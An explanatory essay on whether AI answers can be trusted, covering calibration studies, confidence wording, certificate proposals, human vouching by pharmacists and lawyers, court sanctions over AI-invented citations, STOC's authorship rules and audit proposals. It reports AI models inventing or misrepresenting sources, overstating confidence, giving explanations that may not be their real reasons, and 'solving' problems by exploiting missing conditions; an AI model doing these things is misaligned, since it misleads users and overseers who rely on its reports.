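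Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The wording also had a strong effect. People trusted an answer most if it began "I am sure", less if it began "I am somewhat sure", and least if it began "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were more accurate and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, though, because knowing that the model is unsure about a physics question doesn't help someone who knows no physics to answer it. The customer, however, can ask the pharmacist when the model is unsure.

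Training may explain why assistants seldom write "I'm not sure". *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) studied a reward model, which scores answers during training so that the assistant learns to produce higher-scoring ones. It gave plain statements an average of 4.03, statements with added expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. Human raters were also biased against hedges.

One alternative to a speaker's commitment is a confidence score shown next to the answer, but people disagree about what the score means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users for *When Should I Trust This?* about labels such as "85% confidence". Some took this as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked the answer, so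 she wouldn't have to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. Expressing uncertainty in words is not obviously safer. Warren and colleagues cite 2024 research by Kim and others, which found that openings such as "I'm not sure, but..." affected how far people trusted the model and relied on it, but that the effect depended heavily on the exact phrasing.

Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 5,151 people saw chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with various signs of confidence or sources. These signs slightly affected how people saw the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. Tenney's students, by contrast, punished the witness who had been sure. If the new result holds generally, people don't judge a chatbot more harshly for having been confidently wrong, and a provider has less to fear from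 an overconfident assistant than a witness has from being overconfident. One interviewee said he would be "very mad" about a confident mistake and would probably stop using AI, but he was imagining the mistake, whereas people in the experiment saw the actual outcome.

### A figure for her question

Calibration is measured across many answers, but the customer has only one. A stated confidence of 90% can be accurate on average and still be much too high for questions about new medicines. She cannot discover this from her own use. An assistant that is right only 70% of the time when it states 90% confidence still has a 34% chance of answering her first three questions correctly, compared with 73% for a calibrated one.

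The assistant could refuse to answer whenever it is unsure, but if it can't tell very well which answers are wrong, it will also withhold many right ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and is about as good at spotting its errors as many real models. To bring its errors down to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers. The researchers would rather have the model answer and express its doubts faithfully, so that "I'm confident" indicates that it would give the same answer if asked again, and "I'm unsure" that it might well give a different one.

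This applies to a single answer, and the customer can check it by asking again in a new conversation. But it makes the model something like sincere, not necessarily right. If the training text includes many leaflets saying that similar teas are harmless, the assistant may wrongly call hers harmless every time. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and think that only more knowledge will remove them.

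A model's confidence can also be badly calibrated when the questions are new. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. After they removed those that were unclear or already solved, 87 were left. The model's average estimate for these was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it found only nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% each time.

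Solving nine open problems is impressive, and human mathematicians also misjudge what they can solve. The design also exaggerates the overconfidence somewhat, because if a model's estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the problems it rates above 50% will include more of the overestimates. But that can hardly explain the whole gap between 54 and nine. The estimates were still useful for ranking, since the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could sensibly use them to decide what to try first, but a ranking doesn't help the customer, who has only one herbal tea.

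When an assistant states 90% confidence and is wrong, a user has little to complain about, because the figure, like a published score, allowed for some wrong answers. A person who says he is 90% sure still owes her an explanation of why he is that confident and why he has doubts. The assistant can write such an explanation, but nobody has committed to defending it.

### No certificate, no flat answer

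Jülich (2026), in *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, thinks that confidence, however well calibrated, is the wrong basis for allowing an assertion. He proposes that in high-stakes matters, including health, an AI system may assert or deny something only if it can produce a certificate that others can inspect and challenge, such as a set of cited records together with a computation that an auditor can check. Otherwise the system must answer "Undetermined" and state the type of reason.

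The idea comes from the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that we may assert a mathematical statement only when we have a proof of it. He wouldn't even accept that the digit 7 either appears infinitely often in π or doesn't, unless someone could show which. Jülich doesn't apply this to truth in general. He uses "undetermined" to mean that nobody has yet produced adequate grounds, and the status can change when the public record does. He allows probabilities in a certificate, but argues that they usually describe a class of cases, and don't settle when a system may flatly assert something about a single case.

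Under this rule, the assistant could answer "yes" about the customer's two medicines if it attached the relevant entry from a current reference work, with the doses and exceptions. The entry might show that the "yes" doesn't apply to people with kidney disease, which a 95% confidence figure alone would not show. For the herbal tea, the assistant would have to say "Undetermined: no published study of this combination", which is roughly what a good pharmacist would say.

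The certificate replaces part of what a committed speaker does, because anyone who doubts the claim can examine its grounds without questioning whoever made it. This works best where checking is mechanical. Khaitan and colleagues had all nine solutions checked in Lean, so nobody has to rely on the model's confidence. But even there, a certificate covers only the exact statement it was issued for. Two further "solutions" exploited missing conditions in the written problems, so they were correct for those versions but didn't solve the problems mathematicians had intended. Some of the nine proofs also assume geometric facts that Lean's library can't yet express.

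Certificates for medical claims would be looser than this. Warren and colleagues cite studies in which chatbots misrepresented or invented their sources, and others in which people often didn't open the links they got. Jülich lets experts check certificates on users' behalf. That seems reasonable, but the certificate then protects the customer only if an expert actually checks it. At eleven at night she has a link to a page she can't evaluate, so she is deferring again, this time to whoever wrote the reference work and to the assistant's choice of entry.

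The rule would also withhold a lot of useful advice. If the assistant is right 90% of the time about questions for which it has no certificate, a user with a minor question and no pharmacist nearby might reasonably prefer its best guess, labelled as a guess with the 90% figure, to no answer. If she is asking about two tablets that might damage her kidneys, "Undetermined" is the better answer, because it prompts her to ask someone who can look into it.

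## Can people and institutions answer for what a model says?

If the assistant can't commit itself to an answer, somebody else could. Suppose the pharmacy chain has a pharmacist read each of the assistant's replies before the customer sees it, and sign the ones he agrees with. By signing, he vouches for them and owes the customer a defence of "Yes, at the usual doses" as if he had said it himself. Sparrow and Flenady think a machine's output can justify a belief only if someone vouches for it in this way. The main difficulty, which they also recognise, is that the person vouching often can't check the claim.

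### What a signature adds

Suppose a pharmacy's AI assistant answers customers' questions correctly nine times out of ten. A pharmacist who looks up every answer might sign 98% of the right ones and only 10% of the wrong ones. His signature then raises the odds that an answer is right from 9:1 to about 88:1 (9 × 0.98/0.10). A pharmacist with 200 replies waiting might sign them all, which leaves the odds at 9:1. The customer can't tell the two signatures apart. Both give her someone to complain to, but only the first is evidence that the answer is right.

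Careful checking also takes time. If the pharmacist needs ten minutes to check a reply to a question he could have answered himself in ten minutes, the assistant has saved him no time. So vouching for individual claims makes most sense when they are much easier to check than to produce.

The pharmacist who signs a reply makes what Butlin and Viebahn call a proxy assertion. The model produced the words, but he asserts them, so if they are false, he has told the customer something false. The pharmacy chain could instead certify the assistant in general, for instance by saying that it answers 99% of questions about common medicines correctly. That statement can be true even if the answer this customer got is wrong, so she may have no complaint against the chain for making it.

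The chain could give her one by backing the certificate with money. If it promised $50,000 to anyone hospitalized because of a false answer, and this happened once in 100,000 answers, the promise would cost the chain 50 cents per answer on average. The chain wouldn't need to know which answers are false, just as a fire insurer doesn't need to know which houses will burn down. The promise would give the customer some evidence that the answers are reliable, because a chain that expected many such payments wouldn't make it. If the chain excluded medicines less than a year old, she would learn more about her herbal tea question from that exclusion than from a general disclaimer. She would still have to prove that the answer caused her illness.

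### Lawyers who signed without checking

A lawyer who signs a court filing vouches for what it says. Courts already hold lawyers to this, even when a model wrote the filing and cited cases that don't exist, as models sometimes do.

Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, keeps a database of decisions about such filings. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better models and tools, and he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October. Neither figure measures how often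 lawyers file invented citations. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he includes only decisions that discuss the use of AI, and that the number of fake citations in court filings must be larger.

Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the American entries on 12 October. Of 1,492 cases, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Most of these lawyers had plenty of warning, because a New York court had ordered two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 in a widely reported case in June 2023.

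The typical penalty is small. Only 158 of the 587 entries record a payment, and 116 record a professional sanction. The median payment was $3,000. The largest was $110,204, but such figures can include the other side's legal fees. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reports that a lawyer in Canada has to pay C$31,150 in costs, which an expert called the highest figure from any court or tribunal there. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ended a case through sanctions and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations.

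Suppose checking the citations in a filing takes a lawyer an hour he could have billed at $300. If the penalty for skipping the check is a $3,000 payment, he loses more on average by skipping it only if he is penalized more than 10% of the time. If the penalty is a six-month suspension that costs him $100,000 in fees, the threshold is 0.3%. So the risk to his licence probably deters him more than the usual payment does.

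Courts also look at how a lawyer responds once someone finds the mistake. In February 2026 a federal appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. In an Oregon case, lawyers removed the invented cases from a filing but left in the statements of law those cases were supposed to support. The judge called this a coverup. In Brandom's terms, they had withdrawn a claim while keeping everything they had based on it.

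Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in his filing did not exist. The cases were real, but his account of them was inaccurate, and his only correction was to delete the quotation marks. He signed both versions without opening the decisions. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained over 200 staff. The court didn't punish the firm, but he had to pay $2,500 himself.

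Lawyers still have to check and vouch for each citation when they use a tool made for lawyers, even though the company that sells it vouches for the tool in general. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study in which legal research systems that look up sources still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. In a 2026 case where a lawyer had used such a tool, the court said that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

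Courts offer unusually good conditions for vouching. Anyone with access to a legal database can check within minutes whether a case exists, the other side's lawyers have a reason to look, and a judge can punish whoever signed. Scientists also put their names to their references, but readers seldom have much reason to check them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 hallucinated references. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. The scientists could have checked these references about as easily as a lawyer can check a citation, so a name on a document is weak evidence when mistakes rarely have consequences for the person named.

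### Making authors explain their papers

Checking a mathematical proof takes far longer than checking a citation. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has responded by asking authors to show that they understand what they submit.

STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems, even for people who don't understand the problems or why anyone studies them. The committee worried that it would receive too many papers to discuss properly, and that more of them would be mediocre, because newcomers don't know how high the conference's standards are. It also worried about speakers who couldn't answer basic questions about their own papers.

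STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and perhaps many more without new rules. STOC later posted a public list of 1,665. If each paper needs three reviews, each of the committee's 99 members has about 50 to handle, up from 24, although outside reviewers share the work.

The new rules, which the committee calls experiments, are as follows:

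- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Submissions carry their authors' names and are public. All authors must be human, and they are fully responsible for the contents.
- Authors and reviewers may use AI, but authors must disclose any substantive use.
- Each paper needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author, visible on screen, explains the work.

According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, and a paper without a video counts as withdrawn. The videos stay private.

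Someone who can explain in a talk where a proof's main difficulty lies and how the proof gets round it has probably worked through the argument, though a clear explanation can still contain a subtle mistake. Readers also have someone to question, which they lacked with many of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. The limit of five papers helps too, because a person who could put his name to a hundred AI-written papers has a reason to choose the ones he is surest of.

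Other limits are looser. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, allows 20 papers per author, but only one from people who have never published at a major conference in the field. Jones (2026) reports in *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?* that the preprint server arXiv has also decided to cap how many papers each person can submit. These caps mainly limit the number of papers, and someone could still submit 20 to ICLR without understanding any of them.

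In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow approves of named authors, because someone has to take responsibility for a paper. He thinks the video will discourage people from generating papers with a few prompts, but worries that reviewers will mark down authors who aren't native English speakers. He also worries that the limit of five papers per author could hurt students whose adviser co-writes many papers. The conference began hiding authors' names in 2023, and showing them again is a real loss, because a famous name can make a weak paper look stronger to a reviewer.

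### Whether philosophers should read what a model wrote

Philosophy papers are even harder to check, because experts often disagree about whether an argument works. In 2026 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued that philosophy journals should reject AI-written submissions, and *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, published on Daily Nous, started a debate about his reasons.

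Schwitzgebel accepts that a good argument is good whoever wrote it. But readers have little time and can't judge every detail outside their own specialities, so they need evidence about which texts deserve their attention, such as the fact that an expert wrote them. He thinks an expert's approval of a model's text is worth less, because people who are reading in agreement accept an approximate word when they would have searched for the right one if they were writing. This is a direct objection to vouching. His expert is like the pharmacist with 200 replies waiting, but may sincerely believe he has checked the text.

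The philosopher Dale Miller replied that once a leading journal has published a paper, it no longer matters much whether a human wrote it, because publication there is already strong evidence that the paper is worth reading. An anonymous logician answered that papers in the same journal vary a great deal, and that the author has usually thought about the topic more than any referee. Both points seem right. The author's judgment still matters after referees have approved a paper, but much less than it does in an unsolicited email.

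Eli Alshanetsky agreed with Schwitzgebel about the value of an expert's own words but objected that nobody can verify who wrote them. A ban would rest on authors' promises and editors' hunches, which would favour people the editors already trust. Disclosure rules have the same problem. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) calls for journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences to require detailed statements of how authors used AI, and begins with Kretschmer's own. But a commenter at Daily Nous cites research that found only 76 of 75,000 papers disclosed AI assistance, although far more had surely used it. Authors have little reason to disclose if they expect readers to think less of the paper.

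Another commenter said he used to assume that a difficult passage by a human author made sense and was worth the struggle, but he has no such confidence in a passage by Claude. Reid would recognise the first attitude, and without it a reader needs some other reason to keep going.

Schwitzgebel's case depends partly on his claim that human experts "think differently and better than LLMs", which becomes less secure as models improve. STOC's reason for wanting human authors would still hold, because even a correct and brilliant paper is less useful at a conference if nobody there can answer questions about it.

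### Standards, identifiers and correction logs

Signatures and videos don't help with the millions of chat replies that no person reads before the user does. An institution would have to set a standard for these replies and decide whether models meet it.

*Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans and colleagues, proposes requiring AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. Nobody would have to prove what a model believed or intended. Some institutions would test systems before release, and others would rule on disputed statements afterwards. A false "yes" about two common medicines would probably be negligent, since any current reference work lists the interaction. A flat "yes" about the herbal tea might also be negligent, even if it turned out to be true, because the assistant had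 no good grounds for it.

A body that rules on individual statements could find that the answer the customer received was unacceptable, which a test score can't show. But it would also have great power over what models say, and Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture it and use it for censorship and propaganda. That risk is small for questions about drug interactions and large for questions about elections, which is a reason to begin with the first kind.

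Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, propose a set of records that would make such rulings easier:

- Audit trails. On request, an AI agent would set out its evidence, the tools it used, how it weighed conflicting sources, and what would make its conclusion no longer hold.
- Agent identifiers. Each agent would carry a credential that software can verify, stating who owns or developed it, which version of a model it runs on, and the main data behind that model.
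- Error thresholds. The public would help decide what rate of error is unacceptable for a system that acts on its own in a field such as medicine or law.
- Public logs. Providers would record significant updates to a model and retract outputs that are demonstrably false.

An identifier would solve one of the customer's problems by letting her see whether the version that answered her is the one somebody tested. It could also threaten her privacy. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that records of who produced what, and on whose authority, could be used for surveillance.

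The audit trail is less certain to help. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, and Marchal and colleagues think fixing this will require substantial advances in understanding how models work internally. They also cite evidence that merely seeing an explanation can make users too confident. An auditor who can open the cited records would benefit more from the trail than the customer would.

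An error threshold, like a test score, would have to apply to each kind of question separately. Otherwise a model could stay within a 1% error limit for questions about medicines overall and still get 40% of the questions about new medicines wrong.

A correction log would give a chat reply something like the retraction notice on a journal article. The customer is unlikely to read the log, so the assistant's software could compare new entries with her saved conversations and warn her, much as the pharmacist would telephone her. The provider would have to keep those conversations.

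### What audits of AI developers cover

Today's rules for outside scrutiny of AI developers mostly concern disasters. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A code of practice, which providers can follow to show compliance, generally calls for independent evaluators as well as the company's own tests. It singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Evaluators may look at deception or invented answers where these bear on one of the four. Everyday factual accuracy isn't on the list, so a model that was wrong about one drug interaction in fifty could satisfy the rules.

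Audits for other purposes don't show how accurate a chat assistant is. New York City, for example, requires a yearly independent audit of automated hiring tools, in which the auditor compares how often a tool selects men and women and members of different ethnic groups. An auditor could similarly test a chat assistant's accuracy with new questions each year and publish the result for each kind of question. Accuracy would be easier to audit than catastrophic risks because errors are common enough to count.

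### Claims that need no voucher

Some claims don't need anyone to answer for them, because the hearer can easily check them herself. Computer-checked proofs let mathematicians do this, provided the formal statement is the one they intended. A quotation with a link to its source seems to let ordinary users do something similar.

However, the links often fail. The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026) describes two audits of Perplexity, an AI search engine that links its claims to sources. In the first, Haus Research checked 1,826 citations for factual claims about 210 technology companies and found that 34.7% led to pages that wouldn't open or that contained none of the figures in question. The second found that three linked websites had generated 215,128 "best software" pages aimed at AI search engines and had become the third-largest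 source behind Perplexity's product recommendations. Links to these pages work, and the pages may well support Perplexity's claims, but they give readers no reason to believe them.

Software could prevent some of these failures without human judgment. A program can open a page and check whether the quoted words appear on it, which would have caught the quotations that Brinsa's lawyer filed. It is harder to automate checking whether the page is trustworthy, or whether the next paragraph contains an exception that the reply left out.

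Few everyday questions have answers that a user can check this way. The customer might ask the assistant to add up her bills, which she can check with a calculator, or to find the notice period in her lease, which she can check by reading the clause. If she asks for a dinner suggestion and it is bad, she will soon know. But if she asks whether a rash needs a doctor, or how to approach her landlord about the heating, she can't look up a sentence that settles the matter.

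Her question about the two medicines falls in between. With a link to the official leaflet, she can read for herself that most adults can take them together at the usual doses but people with reduced kidney function should not. She can't learn from the leaflet whether last year's blood test puts her in that group. That is where she most needs a pharmacist or doctor who will look at the result and take responsibility for what they say.
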